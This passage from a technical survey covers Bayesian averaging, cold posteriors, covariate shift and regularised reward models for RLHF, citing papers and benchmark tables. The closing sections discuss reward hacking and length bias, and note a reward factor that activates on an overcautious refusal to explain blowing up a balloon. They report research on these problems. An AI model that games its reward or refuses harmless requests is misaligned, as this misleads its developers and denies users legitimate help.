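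Grünwald and van Ommen admit they chose the example to cause trouble and that an analyst would probably notice the zero points. The effect shrank when only a quarter of the points were zero, or when the easy points merely had less variance than the others. Evidence from real data is mixed. In a 2013 thesis, a hybrid of two versions of SafeBayes did somewhat worse than standard Bayes on most datasets, although it also did poorly on the artificial data. Grünwald and van Ommen cite later work by De Heide in which SafeBayes did substantially better on several real datasets. They also cite an earlier proof that Bayesian inference can fail permanently in a more artificial classification problem.

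They acknowledge in their supplementary material that a learning rate cannot repair every kind of misspecification. The judges who disagree about length are a simple case. With a standard normal prior and 10,000 comparisons at a gap of 1, η would have to be about 0.0004 to lower the prediction at a gap of 3 to the correct 0.75. The prediction at a gap of 1 would then fall to 0.59, below the true 0.69. The remedy is a larger model that includes the share of judges who care about length, and training data with several gap sizes or the judges' identities, so that the labels can determine that share.

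### Posterior weights and votes

Domingos (2000) had earlier argued, in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, that averaging can overfit. The paper compared posterior averaging of rule sets with two simpler methods, bagging and partitioning. Bagging trains a model on each of many random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Posterior averaging had consistently higher error rates, which Domingos attributed to a marked tendency to overfit.

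Minka replied in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002) that the results were not surprising. Posterior averaging assumes that exactly one of the candidates generated all the data, and its weights express only uncertainty about which one. As data accumulate, the weight moves to a single candidate, even if the candidates' error rates are 20% and 19.99%. In Minka's example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three circles. Each circle is one candidate classifier, and an equal vote among them is always right. Posterior averaging gets worse with more data because it gradually puts all its weight on one circle.

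The same thing happens with the two groups of judges. Suppose the candidates are the groups' true length weights, 0 and 2, and every comparison has a gap of 1. The expected log loss is 0.693 for the first candidate and 0.746 for the second. After 1,000 comparisons, the odds in favour of the first are about e^53, so the averaged prediction is 0.5. An equal mixture of the two predicts the correct probability, 0.69, and has a loss of 0.619. Averaging still meets its guarantee, because the guarantee only compares it with single candidates, not mixtures.

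Minka's solution is to apply Bayesian averaging to combinations of models. With a prior on the mixing share, the posterior in this example would concentrate on one half. Domingos was right that posterior averaging predicted worse, but the cause was the set of candidates, which a Bayesian can enlarge. This also offers another explanation for the good results of deep ensembles. Their weights stay equal as data accumulate, so they can represent mixtures that an exact posterior over single networks would lose as it concentrated on one network.

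### Cold posteriors

In neural networks, researchers found that the opposite correction helped. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posterior carefully and found that the averaged prediction was systematically worse than that of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Predictions improved significantly with a "cold" posterior,

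p_T(w | data) ∝ [p(data | w) · p(w)]^(1/T), with T < 1.

Lowering the temperature T concentrates the posterior around its peaks, and as T approaches 0 only the MAP estimate remains. Any improvement from cooling therefore comes from averaging over a narrower range of networks.

One explanation, which Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2021, is that benchmark labels are cleaner than the likelihood assumes. Suppose curators keep a comparison only if three judges agree, and store their agreement as one row. Three judgements for A have likelihood σ(d)³, but the model uses only σ(d). With a standard normal prior on d, the MAP probability for A is then 0.60, instead of the 0.71 that three separate picks would give. Cubing the likelihood counts all three judgements, but the comparisons on which the judges split are still missing, so the retained rows exaggerate how often judges agree. According to *Cold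 Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), this kind of curation explains only part of the effect.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) attributed the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image. The copies are not independent examples, so it is unclear how much each should count in the likelihood. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. On film reviews, the posterior at T = 1 predicted better than both a single network and an ensemble of 50. They added that cooling or warming the posterior may still help under distribution shift.

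These results weaken the original case against the Bayes posterior, but augmentation is not the only possible cause of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with curation alone, with augmentation alone and with the prior alone.

Recent work suggests that the best temperature depends on the prior and on the quality of the approximation. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) derives the best temperature exactly for a simple generative model. It is above 1 when the prior is wide and below 1 when the prior is narrow, and an experiment with a larger generative network showed the same shift. In *Priors Matter* (2025), agents learning to play simple video games performed better at lower temperatures. The paper also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, temperature stops affecting predictions once the sample is large, which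 suggests that the choice matters most when labels are few.

A cold optimum can also result from approximating the posterior. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that, for Gaussian posteriors, cooling an approximation that treats the weights as independent can recover the exact posterior's predictions.

Cooling can help or harm in the earlier example, where accuracy and citations always differed by the same amount. For a new comparison like those in training, with z = (1, 1), the independent approximation gives the log-odds a variance of 0.18, about twice the correct value. Setting T to 0.5 corrects this. For z = (1, −1), the correct variance is 2, but the approximation again gives 0.18, and cooling reduces it to 0.09. A temperature chosen on validation data can therefore make the model more overconfident on unfamiliar comparisons.

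### Temperature as penalty strength

A learning rate η below 1, applied as an exponent on the likelihood, counts each label as less than one observation and so widens the posterior, while a cold posterior is narrower. Either can be right, because labels can carry less or more evidence than the likelihood assumes. If one judge answers the same question three times, the three picks carry little more evidence than one, and η should be near 1/3. If one row stands for three judges, η should be near 3. A preference dataset assembled from several sources may contain both kinds of row.

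With a ridge penalty, one formula covers both corrections:

p(w | data) ∝ exp{[log-likelihood − (λ/2)‖w‖²] / T}.

Here λ sets where the peak is, and T sets how widely the average spreads around it. A cold posterior lowers T and keeps λ fixed. A learning rate η divides the original λ by η and sets T to 1/η, so an η below 1 makes the penalty heavier and the spread wider. In the example of three picks of A with a standard normal prior, η = 0.5 gives a MAP estimate of d = 0.55 and a probability of 0.63, the same as doubling the penalty.

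A developer who tunes η on validation data is therefore tuning both the penalty strength and the amount of averaging. Under a Gaussian approximation centred on the MAP estimate, only the penalty strength affects which response best-of-n sampling selects when it ranks by mean reward, because changing T alone does not change the selection.

If an experiment reports a gain from a tuned Bayesian method and validation selected a temperature close to zero, the gain is in effect from the penalised fit. The result of tuning also depends on the validation measure and inputs. In the regression experiment, tuning by log loss gave a poor η, while tuning by squared error gave a good one. If the training and validation pairs all have a length gap of 1, validation cannot test the forecast of 0.92 at a gap of 3, whichever η or T the developer tries.

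## Inputs unlike the training data

Any deployed model will receive new kinds of input, and validation data from the training distribution cannot test its predictions on them. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs from the one in training, but the rule that links inputs to labels stays the same. For example, a reward model trained on short answers may have to score long reports.

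Averaging predictions over many parameter settings seems well suited to inputs unlike the training data. Many settings fit the training labels about equally well, but their predictions diverge on unfamiliar inputs. A single fit uses only one of these settings, even if the choice is arbitrary. The average prediction moves towards 0.5 where the settings disagree, so it should be less confident where the labels provide little evidence.

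### Confidence far from the data

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) made this argument precise for ReLU networks in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor δ, it eventually stays within one region, where the log-odds grow in proportion to δ. The confidence of a single fit therefore approaches 1 for almost any input. Temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by a constant chosen on validation data, only delays this.

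Now suppose the last layer's weights have a Gaussian posterior with mean μ. As δ grows, the mean m of the log-odds grows in proportion to it, but so does their standard deviation √v. The ratio in MacKay's formula, m/√(1 + πv/8), therefore levels off, and the limiting confidence is at most

σ(‖μ‖ / √(πk/8)),

where k is the smallest posterior variance in any direction. With many labels, k is tiny and the bound is close to 1, so the theorem then guarantees very little.

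The averaged confidence can also keep rising with distance. If m = 2 and v = 1 at δ = 1, the MAP fit gives a probability of 0.88 and averaging gives 0.84. At δ = 3 the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.94, and the averaged probability approaches 0.96 as δ grows. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers acknowledge that Bayesian ReLU networks can remain overconfident far from the data. They add infinitely many ReLU features, which make the variance grow with the cube of the distance. If v were δ³ in the example, the averaged probability at δ = 100 would be 0.58.

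Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by 100 and gave them to a network that distinguished two classes of photograph. Its average confidence was 98.9% with a single fit, 97.6% after temperature scaling and 50.6% with a last-layer Laplace approximation. However, they had chosen the prior variance partly by rewarding low confidence on noise images, so the test resembled the tuning data. Confidence on ordinary test photographs also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

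A more realistic test used pictures of house numbers as inputs to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The Laplace approximation lowered the network's average confidence on these pictures from 62.5% to 45.9%. But it also lowered confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs, so the chance that a random house-number picture got a lower confidence than a random CIFAR-10 photograph rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

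A text cannot be scaled up as a numerical input can, and most language models rescale their final hidden state, which limits the length of that vector. For a reward model, the hidden state of an unfamiliar text is therefore more likely to point in an unusual direction than to lie very far from the training data.

### Early tests on shifted data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods on images altered by 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Deep ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate, and under strong distortion they were also the best calibrated. Ensembles of five gave most of the gain. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the original single networks, so the ensembles' larger total size does not explain their advantage. Temperature scaling worked well under mild distortion, but its calibration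 error rose sharply as the distortion increased.

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, tested the last-layer Laplace approximation on more natural shifts. They used five datasets from WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark whose test data come from, for example, new hospitals or new reviewers. On the shifted data, the Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than the MAP fit and competitive with temperature scaling and deep ensembles.

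Temperature scaling adjusts a single number and involves no posterior, so its similar results suggest that much of the gain came from lowering confidence in general. Another test points the same way. On unfamiliar images, the Laplace approximation lowered the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network from 76.1% to 69.0%, but it barely changed the chance of ranking an unfamiliar image below a familiar one, which was 92.1% for the MAP fit and 92.2% for the Laplace approximation. A deep ensemble reached 94.0%.

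### Weights that the training data leave free

These early results came from approximations that stay close to one or more MAP fits. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior much more faithfully with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive algorithm. They found that averaging could do far worse than a single fit.

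The explanation starts with a pixel that is black (value 0) in every training image. Each first-layer weight w on this pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the likelihood does not depend on w. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, the posterior is the prior for w times the posterior for the other weights. More labels from the same source therefore cannot narrow the distribution of w. The MAP fit sets w to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual priors.

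Suppose w has a standard normal prior and feeds a ReLU unit with no other active input. If a test image has the value 3 at this pixel, the unit's activation is max(0, 3w). This is 0 under the MAP fit, but averaging over w gives a mean of 3/√(2π), or about 1.2. A linear unit would have a mean of 0 because positive and negative values of 3w cancel, but the ReLU sets the negative values to 0.

The problem remains when active inputs also contribute to the unit. If they contribute 1 to its input, the MAP activation is 1, while the averaged activation has a mean of about 1.8 and a standard deviation of 2.1. The later layers were trained on activations without this disturbance, so it can cause a wrong prediction. In the experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each weight had a prior standard deviation of only 0.1, but if noise with a standard deviation of 3 reaches a hundred formerly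 black pixels, their combined contribution to a unit's input also has a standard deviation of 3.

The same thing happens whenever some linear combination of the inputs is constant throughout training. Izmailov and colleagues assume independent Gaussian priors with variance α² on the first layer's weights and biases. If every training input satisfies

c₁x₁ + … + c_m x_m = c₀,

where the squares of all the coefficients, including c₀, sum to 1, then the matching combination of weights and bias, c₁w₁ + … + c_m w_m − c₀b, keeps its prior distribution N(0, α²). The MAP fit sets it to zero. For the proof, they rotate the coordinates so that the constant combination becomes a single input that is always zero. An independent Gaussian prior with equal variances is unchanged by rotation, so the earlier argument applies.

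In the example where accuracy and citations always differ by the same amount, the constant combination is their difference. If a network took these two quantities as inputs, every first-layer unit would have a free weight on that difference. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across an image, so a dependency among the pixels of every small patch is enough to produce free weights.

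Two checks support the explanation. In the sampled networks, the weights along directions in which the training images barely vary had nearly the same distribution as the prior. Adding noise along the 50 directions with the least variation badly hurt the averaged predictions but barely affected the MAP fit, whereas noise along the 50 directions with the most variation affected both similarly.

The model contains a parameter setting that predicts well, but the posterior does not concentrate near it, so this failure differs from the effects of misspecification.

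### How much accuracy averaging lost

With a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, Bayesian model averaging was more than five percentage points more accurate than the MAP fit on ordinary test images. On images made blocky by the strongest "pixelate" distortion, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP fit.

Results on handwritten digits depend on the type of distortion. The table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network, in percent. The middle column shows results for variational inference with independent weights.

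| Test images | MAP fit | Independent-weight approximation | Sampled posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |

The approximation did better than the posterior it approximates because it usually cannot represent the free directions and so understates the variance along them, as in the example with accuracy and citations. This error hides underspecification, but here it limits the damage to predictions. It does not help with a single pixel that is always black, because the approximation can match the prior of one independent weight exactly.

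Bayesian averaging gave mixed results when the test images came from a different dataset. When Izmailov and colleagues tested convolutional digit classifiers on photographs of house numbers, averaging was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP fit. With the fully connected network, all methods did about equally well. When they moved from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, another set of photographs with mostly the same classes, averaging did better than the MAP fit but clearly worse than a deep ensemble. Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 helped against some kinds of noise, but not against distortions in general.

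The same mechanism can make averaging less accurate even without a shift, because more input directions are constant by chance in a small training set. With 50 labelled digits, the MAP fit was 66.4% accurate and averaging was 53.4% accurate. With 100 labels, the accuracies were 74.3% and 65.4%, and with 1,000 there was no difference. These networks had uninformed priors. The small-sample gains described earlier came from averaging with priors learned in pretraining, so they do not contradict this result, but they show how much the prior matters.

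Averaging did better when the shift removed a spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues altered the training images so that ten pixels revealed the label perfectly, then tested on images where they did not. The fully connected network reached 88.7% accuracy with the MAP fit and 90.8% with averaging. The convolutional network reached 48.6% with the MAP fit, 64.3% with averaging and 73.0% with a deep ensemble. Averaging probably helped because some plausible settings relied more on the digit's shape and less on the ten pixels.

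These two kinds of shift need different behaviour from the model. If a direction that was constant in training carries only noise, the model should ignore it, as the MAP fit does. If a shift separates a useful feature from a spurious one, as with quality and length, ignoring the difference between them is not enough, because the MAP fit still relies on their sum and so rewards extra length.

### Why ensembles and linear models escape

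Each member of a deep ensemble is roughly a MAP fit, so weight decay pulls its free weights towards zero, and the ensemble's average ignores the same directions as its members. Without weight decay, these weights stay at their random starting values. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust because the usual starting values are small. Larger starting values made the networks less accurate on most distortions.

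The drawback of this protection is that an ensemble cannot be used to detect changes along the free directions. If every member has a weight of zero on the black pixel, lighting up that pixel does not make their predictions differ. Members can still disagree because they have learned different features, which may explain why ensembles did well at recognising unfamiliar images.

Models that are linear in their parameters avoid the problem because their mean output under a Gaussian posterior centred on the MAP fit equals the MAP output, as noted earlier for rewards. If the training data don't determine a weight and its prior is centred on zero, the weight adds variance to the prediction without changing the mean. That variance can still be used as a warning that an input is unlike the training data.

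In a linear reward head (the last layer that turns frozen features into a score), an input's component in a direction that training left free does not change the mean reward. Nor does it change the mean log-odds of a probe, a small linear classifier trained on a network's hidden states. Suppose a familiar text has log-odds with mean 2 and variance 0.5, which gives an averaged probability of 0.86. If another text differs from it only by a component of size 3 in a free direction, and the prior variance of the weight is 1, the variance rises to 9.5. As intended, averaging then lowers the probability to 0.71 without changing the more likely label.

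However, the warning depends on the frozen features. If the network maps an unfamiliar text to nearly the same hidden state as a familiar one, the linear layer gives both nearly the same score and variance.

### A prior shaped by the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues repaired much of the damage by narrowing the prior in the directions that the training inputs leave free. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, centred to have mean zero, their EmpCov prior for the first layer's weights is

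N(0, αΣ + εI),

where α sets the overall scale, ε is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. In a direction with no variation, the prior variance is only ε. In the example of one ReLU unit, reducing the prior standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 lowers the mean activation from 1.2 to 0.12. The prior uses the inputs but not their labels.

With this prior, the fully connected digit network and a convolutional CIFAR-10 network were about as robust as deep ensembles. For the convolutional digit network, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 32.7% to 58.3%, still far below accuracy on clean images. The prior helped little against fog or extra brightness. Both raise the average pixel value, and adding c to every pixel shifts a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. A second prior that kept this sum near zero helped against both distortions.

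The covariance prior did not help on the images with ten revealing pixels. It lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% and left the convolutional network's almost unchanged. The prior keeps weights close to zero along input directions that vary little, but a spurious feature has to vary in training to predict the labels. The same problem would arise in a reward model that relies on response length, because length varies a great deal. Low variation also doesn't prove that a direction is unimportant. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of digits written on different wallpapers, where the wallpaper could vary more than the digit. The prior helps only if its assumption about which directions matter is right.

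### Penalties under shift

A penalised fit also depends on assumptions about directions that hardly vary in training. Suppose a feature has a true weight of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 across 50,000 comparisons with outcome probabilities near 0.5. Without a penalty, label noise alone gives the estimated weight a standard deviation of 0.89. An error of that size changes the log-odds of a typical validation comparison by less than 0.01, but in a new comparison where the feature has the value 3, it changes them by 2.7, enough to move the probability from 0.5 to 0.94.

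A ridge penalty with λ = 10 reduces the typical error in the weight to 0.10, and the probability in the new comparison becomes 0.57. This penalty would barely affect the weight of a feature with a standard deviation of 1, because the labels determine that weight much more precisely. With λ = 1, the typical MAP probability is 0.82 and averaging lowers it to 0.72, so the stronger penalty helps more than averaging in this example. But if the feature's true weight is 1, the log-odds in the new comparison should be 3, and the penalty with λ = 10 reduces them to about 0.33.

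Validation on unshifted data can't show which penalty is better, since both give almost the same predictions there. The marginal likelihood can't be used to choose the penalty on a weight that the labels leave completely free, because the likelihood is constant in that weight and averaging it over the prior gives the same result for any prior width. When all weights share one λ, its value is determined by the weights that the labels do constrain, and it then applies to the free ones too. Kristiadi and colleagues rejected tuning by validation likelihood alone because it covers only points near the training data, so they added noise images. A developer who knows what shift to expect can tune on examples of it, but this again requires outside information.

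Penalty strength also affects accuracy on the group of inputs the model handles worst. Suppose the better response in each of 100 training comparisons is more accurate by 1 unit. It is also longer by 2 units in 99 of them and shorter by 2 in the other one. The network can memorise this exception using a third feature, which equals 3 in that comparison and 0 elsewhere. The features are then (1, 2, 0) for the 99 comparisons and (1, −2, 3) for the exception. New exceptions have features (1, −2, 0).

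Long training without a penalty converges to the direction with the largest margin, which is (25, 18, 24). This direction fits all 100 training comparisons, but its score for a new exception is 25 − 36 = −11, so it ranks the worse response higher. Giving the rare comparison more weight doesn't change this, because the direction with the largest margin is the same for any positive example weights.

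Under a very strong ridge penalty, the fitted direction is close to the weighted average of the feature vectors. If all comparisons count equally, this average is (1, 1.96, 0.03), which gives a new exception a score of −2.92. If the two groups have equal total weight, the average is (1, 0, 1.5) and the score is 1. The model then ranks both kinds of comparison correctly, although with little confidence. In this example, neither the strong penalty nor the group weights work alone, because the group weights indicate that length is unreliable and the penalty prevents the network from bypassing those weights through memorisation. This fits the earlier image results, where refitting the last layer on group-balanced data with a penalty did nearly as well as a group-aware prior.

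Invariant risk minimisation instead uses group information to penalise a network when the best last layer differs between training environments, such as hospitals or groups of judges. Overfitting can also make this penalty fail. If a network fits every training example almost perfectly, changing its last layer can barely reduce the training loss in any environment, so the penalty is close to zero even if the network relies on spurious features and memorised exceptions.

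### Fine-tuned language models

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested Bayesian methods on six WILDS datasets and fine-tuned pretrained networks on five of them. For the two of these five that involved text, they used DistilBERT, a small language model. One task was to predict the star ratings of product reviews by new reviewers, and the other was to classify toxic comments. They reported accuracy at the tenth percentile of reviewers and in the group of comments where accuracy was lowest, without using the group labels in training.

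Variational inference with independent weights, applied only to the last layer, was among the most accurate methods on both tasks and clearly more accurate than the MAP fit. Part of this advantage came from too much weight decay in the MAP fit. When Seligmann and colleagues reduced it on comments, the MAP fit became more accurate but still did not match variational inference. Last-layer versions of dropout and SWAG were less accurate than variational inference on reviews, so restricting the method to the last layer does not explain the gain.

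Variational inference also adds random noise to the weights during training, which changes the fitted mean. The gain may therefore come from training rather than from averaging at prediction time. Comparing the averaged predictions with those from the mean weights alone would separate the two effects.

Its calibration was no better than the MAP fit's, and it was significantly more overconfident on reviews. SWAG was the least confident method on both tasks. Seligmann and colleagues report that it had the best calibration for language models, but it was underconfident on reviews. No method had both the best accuracy and the best calibration, so developers cannot infer one from the other.

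Deep ensembles helped on the image tasks but did not improve accuracy on either text task. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members ended up near the same peak of the posterior because they all started from the same pretrained weights. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with shared pretraining share errors, which is consistent with this explanation. But the image ensembles also shared their pretrained weights, so shared pretraining cannot fully explain the failure on text, which may be specific to DistilBERT.

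Across the benchmark, last-layer Bayesian methods often matched or beat methods designed for shifted data, including invariant risk minimisation. This is encouraging for approximations that need little compute, but DistilBERT has only 66 million parameters, while current reward models have billions. The results also don't show how averaging over low-rank adapters behaves under shift.

Free weights may pose a risk in adapters. An adapter adds BAh to a layer's output, where h is the layer's input and A and B are the two trained matrices. Developers usually start A at random values and B at zero. If h never has a component in some direction during training, the gradient never changes how A responds to that direction, while B grows as it fits the labels. A new text whose h has a component in that direction then receives a partly random adjustment. Weight decay would eventually remove A's random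 response to that direction, but probably not in a single pass through the data.

A posterior over A would keep its prior spread in that direction, and the effects of that spread may not cancel in the average because later layers are nonlinear. The Laplace approximation avoids this if it treats the log-odds as linear in the adapter weights near the MAP fit. The mean log-odds then equal those of the MAP fit, including any random adjustment left over from the starting values, and the unfamiliar component adds to the variance.

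## Reward models tested on new preference data

The most direct test of a reward model is whether it picks the preferred response in comparisons it has not seen. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) designed a test of this kind, which later work has reused, in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They fine-tuned small language models on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, and held out 8,000 more for testing. They also used three test sets drawn from different distributions than the training data: HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers) and RewardBench.

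These tests measure ranking but not calibration, so averaging a linear reward head's predictions over a Gaussian posterior centred on the MAP estimate cannot improve its results. An ensemble can improve results because its members learn different features.

### Penalties on labels and margins

Label smoothing limits how far apart two scores can move. With enough data it does not change their order, because it maps a true preference p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which rises with p. A margin loss pushes the scores further apart. It replaces −log σ(d) with −log σ(d − m), so the score difference d must exceed m by some amount before the loss becomes small. With three picks of A, a standard normal prior and m = 1, the MAP difference rises from 0.88 to 1.29.

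Neither label smoothing nor the margin loss helped consistently. With 40,000 comparisons, label smoothing lowered the RewardBench score of Gemma 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, from 64.5% to 61.1%, but raised the score of the larger Mistral 7B from 68.2% to 72.1%. The margin loss raised Gemma's score to 66.1% and lowered Mistral's to 62.8%.

Zhu and colleagues proposed iterative data smoothing as the remedy for their three-response example. It changes the labels during training: after each pass, it replaces every label y with (1 − β)y + βσ(d), where σ(d) is the model's current prediction. The model fits pairs with many comparisons quickly, before their labels have moved much, while the label of a pair seen only once drifts towards the model's prediction.

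For a linear reward trained in small steps, this turns out to be a Gaussian prior in disguise:

1. A training step with learning rate α changes the weights by α Σ(yᵢ − σ(w·zᵢ))zᵢ.
2. The label update changes Σyᵢzᵢ by −β/α times the same amount. If tᵢ are the original labels and w⁰ the starting weights, then Σyᵢzᵢ = Σtᵢzᵢ − (β/α)(w − w⁰) throughout training.
3. Substituting this into step 1 gives the gradient of the original log-likelihood minus a ridge penalty of strength β/α, centred on w⁰.

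In the three-response example, suppose C wins its single comparison with A and all rewards start at 0. Data smoothing with β/α = 1 leaves C ahead by 0.18 instead of infinitely far, and with β/α = 2 it puts A ahead by 0.11. When the features also change during training, the match with a ridge penalty is only approximate.

### Penalties on the hidden states

Yang and colleagues penalise damage to the network's features. Ordinary reward-model training discards the part of the language model that predicts the next word and attaches a new reward head with random weights. Early in training, gradients from this random head can distort what the network learned in pretraining. Their generalizable reward model (GRM) keeps both heads on the same hidden states and minimises

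(1 − α) · (Bradley-Terry loss) + α · (text-generation loss).

The simplest text-generation loss, −log σ(β log π(y | x)) with β fixed, falls as the network gives the chosen response y a higher probability π(y | x). Yang and colleagues motivate this loss by supposing that an adversary picks the policy that best exploits the reward model. Their derivation links the reward to the language model by a formula, but the method they tested relaxes that link by using separate heads, so the derivation does not strictly cover it. In practice the loss works like an informed prior, because it favours hidden states that preserve the pretrained ability to generate text.

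On Gemma 2B with 40,000 comparisons, this penalty raised held-out accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% and HHH-Alignment accuracy from 70.3% to 78.7%. An ensemble of three ordinary reward models reached 69.9% on the held-out data and 72.2% on HHH-Alignment. On Mistral 7B, GRM with a linear reward head raised the RewardBench score from 68.2% to 78.3%, while the ensemble reached 69.3%. With 400,000 comparisons, the gain on Mistral shrank to 3.2 points, as one would expect, because prior information matters less when there is more data.

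Yang and colleagues also tried freezing the pretrained features and training only a nonlinear head. Held-out accuracy was 63.9% with 40,000 comparisons and 63.8% with 400,000. Freezing acts as a prior that forbids any change to the features, and this prior is too strong for more labels to correct.

*InfoRM* (2024) limits the information the reward can use. The network maps each response to a distribution over a short vector S, draws a sample from it, and computes the reward from that sample. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives the objective as the log-likelihood of the preferences minus β times the KL divergence from the distribution of S to a fixed prior.

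If that prior is standard normal, an entry of S with mean 0 and variance 1 incurs no penalty and carries no information. An entry with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats, so the network should keep it only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 2.3β. This removes features that do not help to predict the labels, but a length feature that predicts them well can remain.

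The method uses a prior and a KL term, as some Bayesian methods do, but its distribution is over the representation of each response. It fits a single value for each network parameter, so it does not average over models.

### The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, combine a sparse reward with a distribution over both features and weights. Their model, BNRM, describes each response by 1,024 non-negative factors θₖ. A second set of non-negative numbers Φₖ, shared by all responses, states how much each factor counts. The reward is the inner product

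r(x, y) = Σ θₖΦₖ.

Each θₖ may correspond to a recognisable quality if only a few are active for any response. If many Φₖ are near zero, the corresponding factors have little effect on the reward, and Duan and colleagues hope these will include spurious features such as length.

Every θₖ and Φₖ has a Gamma(1, 1) prior, which is the exponential distribution with density e^(−θ). The exact posterior is intractable, so the method approximates it with Weibull distributions, which also cover only positive values. A Weibull distribution has a shape κ and a scale s, and can be sampled by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing s(−log(1 − u))^(1/κ). Gradients can pass through this formula to κ and s. For each response, the language model's hidden state determines κ and s for every θₖ, and a ReLU in the scale allows a factor to switch off completely. The shared weights Φ have separate Weibull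 distributions.

Training maximises

E[log-likelihood of the preferences] − η·KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)) − η·KL(q(Φ) ‖ p(Φ)),

where q is the approximate posterior, p is the prior and η is 10⁻⁵. The extra layer is cheap, adding 1.3% to the training time of a model with 8 billion parameters.

The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Duan and colleagues report. The first four columns of figures are for Gemma 2B with 40,000 comparisons, and the last two are for its successor, Gemma 2 2B, with 400,000.

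| Method | Held-out | HHH | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Held-out, 400,000 | RewardBench, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 61.1 | 76.6 | 79.2 |
| Margin | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 | 77.3 | 74.6 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 | 76.9 | 78.2 |
| GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 | 78.9 | 77.7 |
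| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 77.3 | 80.7 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 | 78.8 | 79.5 |

With the weaker model and fewer labels, BNRM scores highest on three of the four tests. With the stronger model and more labels, GRM matches BNRM on held-out data and InfoRM beats BNRM on RewardBench. Sampling error on 8,000 comparisons is about half a point, so 78.8 and 78.9 are indistinguishable. The ensemble row comes closest to testing averaging alone, and its held-out gains over a single model are 1.1 and 0.3 points.

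BNRM's advantage over plain Bradley-Terry grew as labels became scarcer. On RewardBench, BNRM trained on 1,000 comparisons matched a plain model trained on 20,000. It also held up better when Duan and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random. With 40% flipped, it did about as well as the plain model with 10% to 20% flipped.

Neither BNRM nor GRM consistently did better when 25% of the labels were flipped. On Gemma 2B with 40,000 labels, BNRM scored 71.8% on held-out data and GRM scored 71.1%. With 400,000 labels, GRM led by 75.3% to 74.4%. On Gemma 2 2B, GRM led with 40,000 labels and BNRM led with 400,000.

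### Length and the meaning of the factors

Duan and colleagues tested length bias on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the rejected responses are deliberately longer and better formatted than the preferred ones. The correlation between response length and reward was 0.488 for plain Bradley-Terry and 0.123 for BNRM, which used no labels marking length as spurious.

The model's choices improved much less. Accuracy on these comparisons rose by 2.7 points, from 33.6% to about 36%, still well below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model whose scores correlate only weakly with length overall can still strongly favour the longer response within each pair, and formatting may also mislead it. Across the whole benchmark, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.4%. Almost all of this gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose by 11.4 points. The changes in chat, mathematics and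 code added up to only about one point.

The factors are easier to inspect than a hidden state, but they do not always represent good qualities. Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to interpret three example factors from the 20 with the largest shared weights. One activates on mishandled safety questions, most strongly on a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Since both θₖ and Φₖ are non-negative, this factor can only add to the reward, so other factors have to outweigh it for the model to rank such a refusal below a helpful answer.

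### Which part of the method helps

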